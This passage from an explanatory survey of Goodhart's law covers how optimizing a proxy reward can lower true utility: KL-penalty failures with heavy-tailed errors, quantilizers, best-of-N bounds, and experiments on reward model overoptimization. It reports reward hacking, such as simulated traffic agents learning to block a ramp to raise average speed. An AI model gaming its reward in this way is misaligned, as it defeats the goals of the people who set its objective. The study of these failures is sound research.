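In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome, U is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors come with the smallest values of U. Expected U falls towards zero as the threshold on V rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. But a lighter tail also means that fewer options qualify at a given threshold, so the faster fall alone does not contradict the idea that heavy tails are the danger. If we measure pressure by the share of options kept, the tail makes no difference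 in the limit. Keeping the top thousandth leaves an average U of about 0.001 whatever the tail.

### Penalizing distance from a base model

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human feedback. They train a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model to increase the reward model's score, which is V. To keep the language model from drifting to answers that the reward model scores wrongly, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version they started with.

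The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives an answer x with probability Q(x) and the new model gives it with probability P(x), the divergence is the sum over all answers of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is measured in nats and is zero if the two models behave identically. One might hope that a small divergence keeps the new model close enough to the base model to be safe.

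Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails for heavy-tailed scores. By their Theorem 1, if V has a heavy tail under the base model, then for any target and any limit on the divergence, however small, some distribution of answers stays within the limit and has an average V above the target. To prove this, they raise the total probability of answers with V above some very high level t to an amount proportional to 1/t. As t rises, the gain in average V stays roughly the same and the divergence shrinks to zero.

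In the Pareto example, a small divergence from the base model is enough to raise the average V substantially. The base model gives an answer with V above 1,000 about once in 10^10 tries. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time has an average V of about 20 and a divergence of 0.17 nats. A model that gives answers with V above a million once in 100,000 tries has about the same average V, with a divergence of 0.0002 nats. With normal errors, the same gain in V would take about 200 nats.

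Expected U hardly changes. Theorem 2 shows that if U has a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small change in expected U. For a standard normal U, a divergence of 0.0002 nats allows a change of at most about 0.02. The new model therefore gets an enormous reward but looks almost identical to the base model and is hardly more useful.

Theorem 3 extends this to models that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, when the reward depends only on the finished text. Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which U and the error are independent, both have light tails, and U has no upper limit. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty then achieves as high an expected U as we like, provided the penalty is weak enough.

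The unfavourable theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, which could let U grow too. They are more worried about training that keeps the divergence fixed. Suppose a model can change the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme those errors are. Once the reward is very high, the model gains more reward by giving up some quality to exploit more extreme errors than by exploiting errors less often, so they expect U to end near its starting level.

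A reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart in their sense, but capping the reward can introduce a new error. In their example, designers cap the reward of a trading program whose profits really are heavy-tailed, so the program has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### What measured tails can show

Whether these results matter in practice depends on the tails of actual reward models' score distributions. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavier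 tail.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add about 13.4 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a model could instead give only answers whose reward was in the top 1 in about 600,000, which would raise the average reward far more. These results give no evidence that catastrophic Goodhart could occur at a low divergence.

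This is only partly reassuring about those two models. A light-tailed V suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The experiment also didn't test whether the error is independent of U. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it isn't, because the 2022 study of learned objectives found that U fell under strong optimization, which shouldn't happen with independent, light-tailed errors. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

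Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue from the theorems about tails that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The Pareto example supports the claim about locating failure, since U peaks at around 10,000 candidates because of errors above 1, and a test of 1,000 candidates has only about a one-in-ten chance of including such an error. They also argue that a strong Goodhart effect, in which U falls as V rises, is plausibly the default. The theorems don't establish this, because they show what follows from each combination of tail and dependence but not which combinations are common.

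### Guarantees from the average error

Designers who don't know the tail of the error distribution can still bound the chosen answer's average error if they know the average squared error over the base model's answers. Let ε be the square root of that average. If an optimizer draws N answers and keeps one, the chosen answer's squared error can't exceed the sum of the squared errors of all N. That sum averages Nε², so the average error of the chosen answer is at most ε√N.

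The limit is proportional to the error when N is fixed, and it grows with the square root of the pressure when the error is fixed. Suppose U runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. The error of the chosen answer averages at most 0.1 with 100 candidates. With 10,000 candidates the limit is 1, the whole scale, and the guarantee is worthless. (The Pareto errors fall just outside this result, because their average squared error is infinite.)

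*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a bound on regret, which is how much worse the chosen answer is than what some better policy would give. The regret is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good answer. The second is ε√N. The best N balances the two terms and, with everything else fixed, gives a bound that grows roughly like ε^(2/3).

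They also prove that for some combinations of base model, U and V, the regret grows like ε√N, up to logarithmic factors, so no better general guarantee is possible for best-of-N selection. The regret can be much smaller for particular errors, as in the normal case.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there is a case in which the regret is at least ε√C/4. Here C is the coverage, which measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the base model does. If the better policy picks evenly from the base model's best 1% of answers, C is 100, and when ε is 0.01 the minimum regret in that case is 0.025.

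They present a method that achieves this rate, up to a constant factor. It discards answers with V below a cutoff and picks each remaining answer with probability proportional to how often the base model gives it times how far its V exceeds the cutoff. The guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, but the best setting depends on ε and C, which the designers may not know.

The method works because it penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, and the chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the ratio P(x)/Q(x). In the Pareto example, the two models with an average V of 20 had KL divergences of 0.17 and 0.0002 nats. Their chi-squared divergences are both about 500,000, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out both.

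Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, limit the harm by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores before choosing the highest. The noise is also meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With enough candidates, noise of scale σ has the same effect as the e^(kV) rule from the dinner example with k = 1/σ. If the errors are normal with variance s², the overstatement of the chosen answer levels off at s²/σ, whereas without noise it keeps growing with N. For an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise of scale 0.5, the limit is 0.02. However, the noise also makes the optimizer less responsive to real differences in U, and it doesn't help if V has an unlimited heavy tail, because the largest errors eventually exceed the noise.

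A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of options by V. Bounding its loss requires only e, the average size of the error over the base distribution. The quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, so its own average error is at most e/q. No rule under the same limit has a higher expected V. The three-step proof for errors that are small everywhere therefore also works with e/q in place of ε, and the quantilizer's expected U is at most 2e/q below the best any such rule can achieve.

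For the Pareto error, with e = 0.02, this bound is 0.4 for the top tenth and 40 for the top thousandth, but the actual losses are below 0.01 and about 0.04. The bound is so much larger because it must hold for the worst arrangement of errors. For example, if V overrates one option in a hundred by 2 and is right about all the others, e is also 0.02, but a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% may pick only overrated options.

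Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, stated the result as a limit on hidden harm. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the limit. Drawing from the top 10% of the base distribution causes at most ten times as much harm in expectation as drawing from all of it, and drawing from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. The base distribution could be the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely each one is. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how safe those actions are. If people cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% might cause one in every ten.

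The post *when to use quantilization* explains that this guarantee assumes V may miss harms but not benefits, and that the hidden harm of the base distribution is limited on average. Under those assumptions, no other rule has a better guarantee. If hidden harms have a firm limit but hidden benefits don't, maximizing V may be better. If both are unlimited, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. Copying is also better when options have nearly the same V, since selection then adds risk for almost no gain.

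A quantilizer's guarantee weakens when it makes repeated decisions. Suppose harm comes only from one particular pair of actions. A quantilizer that draws each action separately from the top eighth of options can make that pair 64 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If it instead ranks whole pairs and draws from the top eighth of them, it can make that pair at most eight times as likely.

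## Why behaviour can jump while the objective shifts gradually

In the dinner example, a gradual rise in the score of the peanut noodles changed a full maximizer's choice all at once. Other agents adjust smoothly when their objective shifts. Whether behaviour jumps depends mainly on the shape of the feasible set and on how hard the agent optimizes.

### Open water and a square harbour

Suppose a boat has to get as far as it can in the direction 20 degrees north of east. U is its progress in that direction, in kilometres. The boat steers by a faulty compass, so V is its progress in a slightly different direction.

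On open water, with fuel for exactly 1 km, the feasible set is a disc, and the boat sails straight in the direction the compass gives. If the compass is off by an angle θ, the boat makes cos θ km of true progress, which is 1 − cos θ km less than it would with a correct compass. For small angles the loss is about θ²/2, with θ in radians, so an error of 10 degrees (0.175 radians) reduces progress by about 1.5%.

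Suppose the boat instead starts in the middle of a square harbour, 2 km on each side, with plenty of fuel and with walls that run north–south and east–west. The north-east corner is the best destination, with 1.28 km of true progress. The boat still ends there if the compass errs towards the south by less than 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, V points due east, and every point on the eastern wall ties for best under V. With a larger error, the boat ends in the south-east corner, 2 km away from the north-east one, where its true progress is 0.60 km.

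| Compass error towards the south | Progress lost on open water | Progress lost in the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.4% | 0% |
| 10° | 1.5% | 0% |
| 19° | 5.4% | 0% |
| 21° | 6.6% | 53% |
| 45° | 29% | 53% |
| 90° | 100% | 53% |

The threshold also depends on the direction of the error. If the compass error is towards the north, the boat's behaviour doesn't change until the error reaches 70 degrees, but the boat then ends up 0.60 km behind its starting point.

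One inequality explains both columns of the table. As in the 2ε proof, the regret is at most how much the discrepancy differs between the chosen point and the best one. Because the objectives are linear, the discrepancy also has an arrow, the error arrow (V's arrow minus U's), and it changes by at most that arrow's length for each kilometre travelled. The regret is therefore at most the length of the error arrow times the distance between the two points. On open water, the length and the distance both grow in proportion to θ, so the loss grows with θ². In the harbour, the distance is zero up to the threshold and 2 km just after it.

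A jump caused by a tiny error therefore does little harm. If the intended direction were 1 degree north of east, a compass error just over 1 degree would send the boat to the other corner, 2 km away, but it would lose only 3.4% of its progress. The boat loses a lot at 20 degrees because the error was already large when the choice changed.

Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, derive how fast regret shrinks when an agent estimates a linear objective from n noisy measurements. The typical estimation error ε shrinks like 1/√n. If the feasible set is a ball, regret shrinks like ε², so a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth and the regret to a hundredth. If several points tie for best under U, regret shrinks only like ε. In a box with one clearly best corner, regret falls exponentially with n. They also show that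 rare extreme measurements can prevent the fastest rates unless the agent trims them before averaging.

Even when the boundary is round, a small error can cause a substantial loss. Yang and Yuan show that the loss is larger on flatter boundaries, because a small turn of the objective moves the best point further. If the boat could travel 3 km sideways but only 1 km forwards, so that its range was an ellipse, an error of 10 degrees would lose nearly 12% of the achievable value.

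Research on systems that predict an objective and then optimize it reaches similar conclusions. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) notes that when the available options form a ball or ellipsoid, the decision changes smoothly with the prediction. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (2019) says that on round sets, the length of the predicted objective vector indicates how much confidence the decision deserves. An error of length 0.02 can turn a vector of length 1 by at most about 1 degree, but a vector of length 0.1 by nearly 12.

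### Misjudged weights when returns diminish

Smooth behaviour can also come from what people value. Suppose an agent divides a household's budget among several goods. U is the sum, over all the goods, of each good's weight times the natural logarithm of the amount bought, so each extra pound spent on a good adds less than the last. U is highest when the agent spends on each good in proportion to its weight.

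If two goods deserve equal weight but the agent splits the budget 55 to 45, the household is as badly off as if it had lost 0.5% of its money. A 60 to 40 split is like losing 2.0%, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

The same pattern holds on average when the agent is unsure of every weight. Suppose it misjudges each weight by a factor of e^δ, where δ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

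1. The agent spends on each good the right share times e^δ, divided by the average of e^δ over all the goods so that the shares still sum to one. (The averages here count each good in proportion to its true weight.)
2. The loss per unit of weight is the average of ln(right share / actual share), which equals ln(average of e^δ) minus the average of δ.
3. The average of δ has an expected value of zero.
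4. The expected value of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the expected value, and e^δ has an expected value of e^(σ²/2). So the expected value of ln(average of e^δ) is at most σ²/2.

The expected loss is therefore at most σ²/2 per unit of weight. It is close to that limit when σ is modest and many goods matter, and about half the limit for two equal goods. If σ is 0.1, which means misjudging weights by about 10%, the limit is equivalent to losing 0.5% of the budget. The equivalent loss rises to 2% if σ is 0.2 and 39% if σ is 1.

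The errors on different goods need not be independent for the limit to hold, and an error shared by all the goods cancels out. But the errors must not be biased against particular goods. If the designers gave half the goods only a tenth of the weight they deserved, the loss would be equivalent to more than 40% of the budget. The errors must also have light enough tails for e^δ to have a finite average.

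The calculation also doesn't cover forgotten values, because e^δ is never zero. An agent that gives a good no weight buys none of it, and the logarithm makes that loss infinite. The logarithm also makes the agent buy some of every good to which it gives positive weight. If the value of each good grew linearly instead, the agent would spend everything on whichever good seemed to give the most value per pound, and misjudging two nearly equal goods by 1% could move the whole budget from one to the other.

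### Why finite decision problems have corners

We can again describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, discounting later visits by a factor of γ per step. If the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the set of possible frequencies has corners, even if the agent may act at random. For example, with one situation, two actions and a γ of 0.9, the two frequencies always add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The possible policies then form a line segment whose corners are its endpoints, (10, 0) for always taking the first action and (0, 10) for always taking the second.

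With more situations, the frequencies must balance, so the discounted visits to each situation equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead to it. These conditions are linear equations, and no frequency can be negative, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this polytope is the smallest convex shape containing the frequencies of all the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. With ten situations and four actions, there are about a million (4^10) deterministic policies. Policies that act at random are mixtures of them.

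A policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so the objective is a linear function on the polytope of possible frequencies. A linear function reaches its highest value at some corner of the polytope. That corner stays best for a range of objectives, and behaviour changes only when the objective moves outside that range.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example where an agent on a line gets a reward of c times its position. The agent goes right whenever c is positive and left whenever c is negative. Cutting c from 5 to 1 doesn't change its behaviour, but moving c from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses its direction. Errors about the world can have the same effect. If an agent is barely faster than the treadmill it stands on, making the treadmill slightly faster abruptly changes the best policy.

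Many corners need not mean large jumps. If the harbour had 36 equal sides and each corner was 1 km from the centre, neighbouring corners would be only 0.17 km apart, and the boat would behave almost as it does on open water. In a decision problem, neighbouring corners usually differ in the action taken in just one situation. But if that situation comes early, the different action can lead the agent into very different situations afterwards.

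### A pit in a grid world

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that shows such a jump. An agent starts in the top-left cell of a five-by-five grid and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the bottom-right cell, eight steps away. Each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode with a reward of −10. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

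Suppose the designers enter the wrong reward for the pits. An agent walking along the top row reaches a cell next to a pit after three steps. From that cell the goal is five steps away, so walking on is worth 10 × 0.95⁴ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) = 7.774. If the agent steps into the pit instead, it gets the pit's reward immediately. The agent should therefore ignore the pit until the pit's programmed reward exceeds 7.774, the same threshold Jueng found numerically.

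| Programmed pit reward | Best policy under V | True return |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (as intended) | Walk to the goal | 6.38 |
| 0 | Walk to the goal | 6.38 |
| 7.7 | Walk to the goal | 6.38 |
| 7.8 | Walk into a pit | −8.86 |
| 20 | Walk into a pit | −8.86 |

An error of 17.7 points has no effect, but increasing it by 0.1 drops the agent's return from the best possible to the worst. The agent's actions change by only a single turn at one cell. The threshold depends on how patient the agent is, as set by the discount factor γ. It would be about 6.2 with a γ of 0.9 and about 9.2 with a γ of 0.99.

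The same jump can be nearly harmless. If the designers valued the pit at 7.7 and the program set it at 7.8, the agent would still abandon the goal for the pit, but the true return would fall by only 0.06.

Trained agents don't always switch policies at the threshold predicted by theory. Jueng set the pit reward to 5, well below the threshold, and trained ten agents by trial and error. All ten learned to walk into a pit, although under V that policy is worth 4.0 and walking to the goal is worth 6.38. The pits were closer than the goal and ended the episode, so the agents seldom got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng at first thought the agents were exploiting a bad reward, but classes the result as a failure of exploration. With a pit reward of 20, the agents also walked into a pit, but they were then maximizing V correctly. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not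 tell the two failures apart.

### How much a jump can cost

We can bound the loss from any such jump if we know how much of the objective is wrong. Suppose another objective W has replaced a share t of the intended objective U, so that the resulting objective is V = (1 − t)U + tW.

1. The agent picks the outcome with the highest V, so (1 − t)U(chosen) + tW(chosen) ≥ (1 − t)U(best) + tW(best).
2. Rearranging gives (1 − t) × [U(best) − U(chosen)] ≤ t × [W(chosen) − W(best)].
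3. W(chosen) − W(best) can't exceed the range of W, the gap between its highest and lowest feasible values.

The regret is therefore at most t/(1 − t) times the range of W. If U and W both have a range of 1 and t is 0.05, the agent loses at most 5.3%, about half of what the 2ε bound allows for the same mixture. The limit rises to 25% when t is 0.2 and to 100% when t is 0.5, at which point it guarantees nothing.

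The loss can jump from zero straight to the limit. If one plan has a U of 1 and a W of 0, and another has a U of 0.95 and a W of 1, the agent keeps to the first until t reaches about 0.048. It then switches to the second and loses 0.05 of U, the most that the limit allows. If t keeps rising, the agent can only move to plans with a higher W and a lower U, so the loss rises in steps and never falls.

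When the set of options is round, the limit is far too pessimistic. If U and W are perpendicular arrows of equal length, replacing 5% of the objective turns it by about 3 degrees. On open water, the boat would lose about 1.4 metres as a result, compared with a limit of 105 metres.

The limit is reassuring only if t is small when W has the same range as U, and t may be large even when the error looks small. Proxy B is wrong about a single dish, but writing it as a mixture gives a t of 0.49, however many other dishes there are. In the grid world, only one setting is wrong, the pit reward, but by the time the agent switches, the error's range equals the range of U, and t is one half.

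The range of W also depends on what the agent can do. A new option that scores very high on W can widen the range even if the objective stays the same, so a guarantee worked out for a weak agent may not hold for a stronger one. And 5.3% of U's range may be a lot if one disastrous outcome, like the noodles at dinner, stretches that range.

### Agents that choose partly at random

All these jumps depend on the agent being a full maximizer. An agent that spreads its choices over several good actions changes more gradually. One way to get such an agent is to add a bonus of α times its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the expected return from that action, including future bonuses. This is the e^(kV) rule from the dinner example, applied at every step with pressure k = 1/α.

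Xu proves that the bonus removes the jumps. If the reward changes by at most ε, the probability of any set of actions in any situation changes by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the limit is 10 percentage points. A smaller α, meaning more pressure, raises the limit, and the jumps return when α is zero. The drawback of the bonus is that the agent sometimes takes actions it rates below the best.

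Xu also looked for jumps in a language model with 72 billion parameters. Its training used three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Xu trained two versions that were identical except for a slight change to the safety reward model. They performed quite differently on a range of new tests, including tests of human values, even though the reward model for human values had not changed. In a third version, removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference.

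Xu found that changing the safety reward altered behaviour on human values, as we would expect in a wholesale flip. But Xu doesn't report how large the change was, so we can't tell whether the response was disproportionate. Some of the difference in behaviour may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Rising and then falling along a wall

In the harbour, true utility can also rise and then fall under the same proxy. Suppose the compass points 10 degrees south of east, an error of 30 degrees, and the boat always moves in whichever direction raises V fastest. It first sails straight to the eastern wall, and its true progress rises to 0.88 km. It can't go further east, so it slides south along the wall, which still raises V a little. When it reaches the corner, its true progress has fallen to 0.60 km.

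Karwowski and colleagues give this explanation for overoptimization in general. An agent that starts inside the polytope moves along V's arrow, and U rises too as long as the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. When the agent reaches a face of the polytope, it turns to follow the part of V's arrow that lies along the face. U may then keep rising or start to fall. In two dimensions, it can fall only if the angle between U and V is larger than the angle between V and the line perpendicular to the wall. In the harbour those angles are 30 and 10 degrees. The agent may meet many faces on its way to the best corner, and U could start to fall at any of these turns. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this kind of path.

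The 19.3% of their experiments that showed such a drop came from four kinds of small problem:

- square grids from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 cells
- grids with a cliff, where a move next to the edge ends in a fall half the time
- random problems with 2 to 512 situations and two to four actions
- branching trees two to nine levels deep

The two rewards blended to make each proxy were random, with between 10% and 90% of their values set to zero. The experiments varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and covered 27 levels of training pressure. Results were much the same with the entropy bonus as with a simpler rule that picks actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/α) but leaves the bonus out of Q.

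The study produced 30,400 data points. The 19.3% figure includes every drop, however slight, and small drops were much more common than large ones. In follow-up runs on random problems, the average drop, including runs with no drop, was about 0.3% of the range of U for agents that ignored the future and about 1% for the most patient agents. Drops tended to be larger and peaks earlier when the angle between U and V was larger, but the angle explained only 8% of the variation in drop size. The number of situations made no clear difference.

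The 19.3% also depends on how the rewards were generated. Random rewards in small problems don't resemble objectives that people write or that a network learns from feedback, so we shouldn't read the figure as the chance of overoptimization in a real system. The geometric explanation applies more generally, to any finite problem with a linear objective.

### Stopping before the turn

The explanation suggests when the agent should stop. Suppose the designers know that the true objective, U, lies within an angle θ of V. If the agent moves at an angle φ to V, its direction is at most φ + θ away from U. U is sure to rise if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. When V's arrow has length 1, cos φ is the gain in V per unit of distance moved, so the agent should stop when that gain falls to sin θ.

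So the rule is to stop once the gain in V per unit of distance falls below sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this gain never increases along a path of steepest ascent, so once it falls below the cutoff, no later stretch can be safe. In the harbour, the boat gains 1 km of V per kilometre on its way to the wall and only 0.17 km per kilometre while sliding along it. If the designers know the compass is off by at most 30 degrees, the cutoff is 0.5, and the boat stops at the wall with 0.88 km of true progress.

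The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it also lost some of the true reward. The average loss was about 10% in the random problems, 20% in the trees, 30% to 41% in the grids and 44% in the grids with a cliff. Losses varied a lot, and half of the runs in the random problems lost almost nothing. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as *any* objective within the angle θ would start to fall, even if the true one would go on rising. If the compass had pointed 10 degrees north of east, the same cutoff would have stopped the boat at the wall with 1.00 km, although sliding north to the corner would have brought it to 1.28 km.

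Even in the runs where a drop would have happened, stopping early often did more harm than good. A line fitted to those runs implies that stopping helps only if the drop would have been more than about a fifth of the range of U. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a drop is essential. The rule also needs a trustworthy value of θ. If the real angle is larger than the designers think, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule. Visit frequencies also take a lot of resources to estimate in large problems.

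The rule could lose less utility if the designers have a slow but accurate way to judge the true objective, such as asking experts. The agent would optimize until the rule required it to stop, and the designers would then use the experts' judgments to get a better proxy with a smaller θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the best policy under U, provided the proxies keep getting closer to U.

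## Experiments with trained agents and learned reward models

Karwowski and colleagues used random rewards. Other researchers have trained agents on proxies that people wrote by hand or that a network learned from judgments, then scored the agents on something closer to U. Most of this work follows the approach of two studies from 2022.

### Nine hand-written proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine imperfect proxies for four simulated environments. Depending on the environment, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained each agent on the proxy V and scored it on the true objective U. They repeated this with neural networks of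 different sizes, the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | What U counts | How V differs | Does U fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Commute time, acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Commute time, acceleration | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Commute time, acceleration | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
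| Traffic | Commute time, acceleration | Monitors speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Economic, health and political costs | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No |
| COVID | Economic, health and political costs | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points, smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Points, smooth movement | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
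| Insulin | Expected cost of care | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, gradually |

The clearest case is the traffic proxy that rewards average speed. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most vehicles were already on the highway, but the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

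These sudden declines resemble the jumps in the harbour and the grid world, but V itself stayed the same throughout. Blocking the ramp always earned a higher V than merging, but the small networks didn't learn to do it. Network size is closer to capability than to optimization pressure, because a larger network can represent more policies. So the study shows that U can drop suddenly as capability grows, but not how U responds as the error shrinks.

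Wrong weights caused a decline in one case out of four. Proxies that replaced a valued feature, ignored one, added one or measured one in only some places caused a decline in four cases out of five. This agrees with the models of omitted values, in which a wrong weight usually does less harm than an omission. However, there are only nine cases, and the errors may not be equally large.

Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. In traffic, they rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps, and finer control left V about the same while U fell. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and U fell slightly. For a Riverraid agent whose proxy undervalued smooth movement, U rose and then fell during training, even though making the network larger had not lowered U with such a proxy. A proxy that looks safe when one kind of capability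 grows may therefore fail when another does.

All nine errors were small changes to a formula. Most were also fairly small as measured by correlation, which is based on averages. V and U were positively correlated over the agents' own episodes in every environment tested except the traffic one with average speed. The correlation was usually lower late in training than early, but still high. The uniform error can't have been small wherever U fell a lot, because by the 2ε proof a good maximizer loses little U when the uniform error is small.

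In the insulin case, it isn't obvious which function should be U. An emergency visit costs about $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so extra insulin raises the cost of care if it takes more than about 4,200 units to avert one visit. The agents that best protected the patient's health were too expensive, and Pan and colleagues counted that as misalignment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reverses these roles in the same simulator, with health as U and cost as V.

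That paper also finds that correcting V for only a few of the agent's moves may be enough to restore the best performance. Rival methods, which learned the reward from scratch or corrected it less selectively, often got worse or fluctuated as they collected more judgments. The paper attributes this to the sensitivity of these environments, where small changes in reward can cause large changes in performance. This fits the geometry of corners, but the evidence comes from unstable training runs in which nobody set the size of the error in advance.

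### Learned objectives and a gold model

The other 2022 study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, examined how the quality of answers changes when a language model is optimized against a learned reward model. Measuring this with human judges would have required an enormous number of judgments, so the study used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, served as U. Gao and his colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Each smaller model then served as a proxy V, which the language model optimized either by writing n answers and keeping the one with the highest V (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning.

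The measure of pressure is a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 candidates correspond to 5.9 nats and a d of about 2.4. Measured from its starting level, the gold score closely followed one of two curves:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d)

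Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it later bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and it returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. (This second formula fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

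The gain from best-of-n declines slowly after its peak. If the curve peaks at 1,000 candidates, the gain at 100,000 is still 89% of its maximum, whereas in the Pareto example a hundredfold increase beyond the peak removed over nine-tenths of the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The slow decline is therefore well supported up to 60,000 candidates, but the formula is a guess beyond that.

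β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. For a given α, halving β doubles both the height of the best-of-n peak and its distance from the start. More data also helped, though less regularly. Reward models of every size did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved above that. Four passes over the same comparisons didn't give the improvement that four times as many comparisons did.

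This is some of the best evidence that a learned objective improves gradually as its error shrinks. The study varied both the error and the optimization pressure, and found no threshold at which a slightly worse reward model became much more harmful. It also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same average error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whether the error came from too small a network or too little data. However, none of these errors was tiny, and the study did not measure the uniform error.

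The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically as the number of candidates grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, an answer about a tornado from 100, and an answer about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored these answers at 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, so gold scores can also differ from human judgment.

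The curves don't measure the harm from any mistake that the gold model and the proxies share, or from any gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. Both omissions would make the real loss larger than the measured one.

When the experiment was repeated with a language model five times as large, the model gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is a poor way to compare the optimization pressure that different methods apply.

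### Newer curves

The same kind of curve has appeared in several later settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula was also a good fit for GPT-4-judged win rates from methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected among up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The peak gold score rose roughly as √(ln M).

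They derive this from a simple model in which the true utilities of answers are independent normal variables:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers.
2. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected U is just the average.
3. An agent that relies on the data therefore can't do better than the best of those 2M answers.
4. The best of 2M normal draws is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average.

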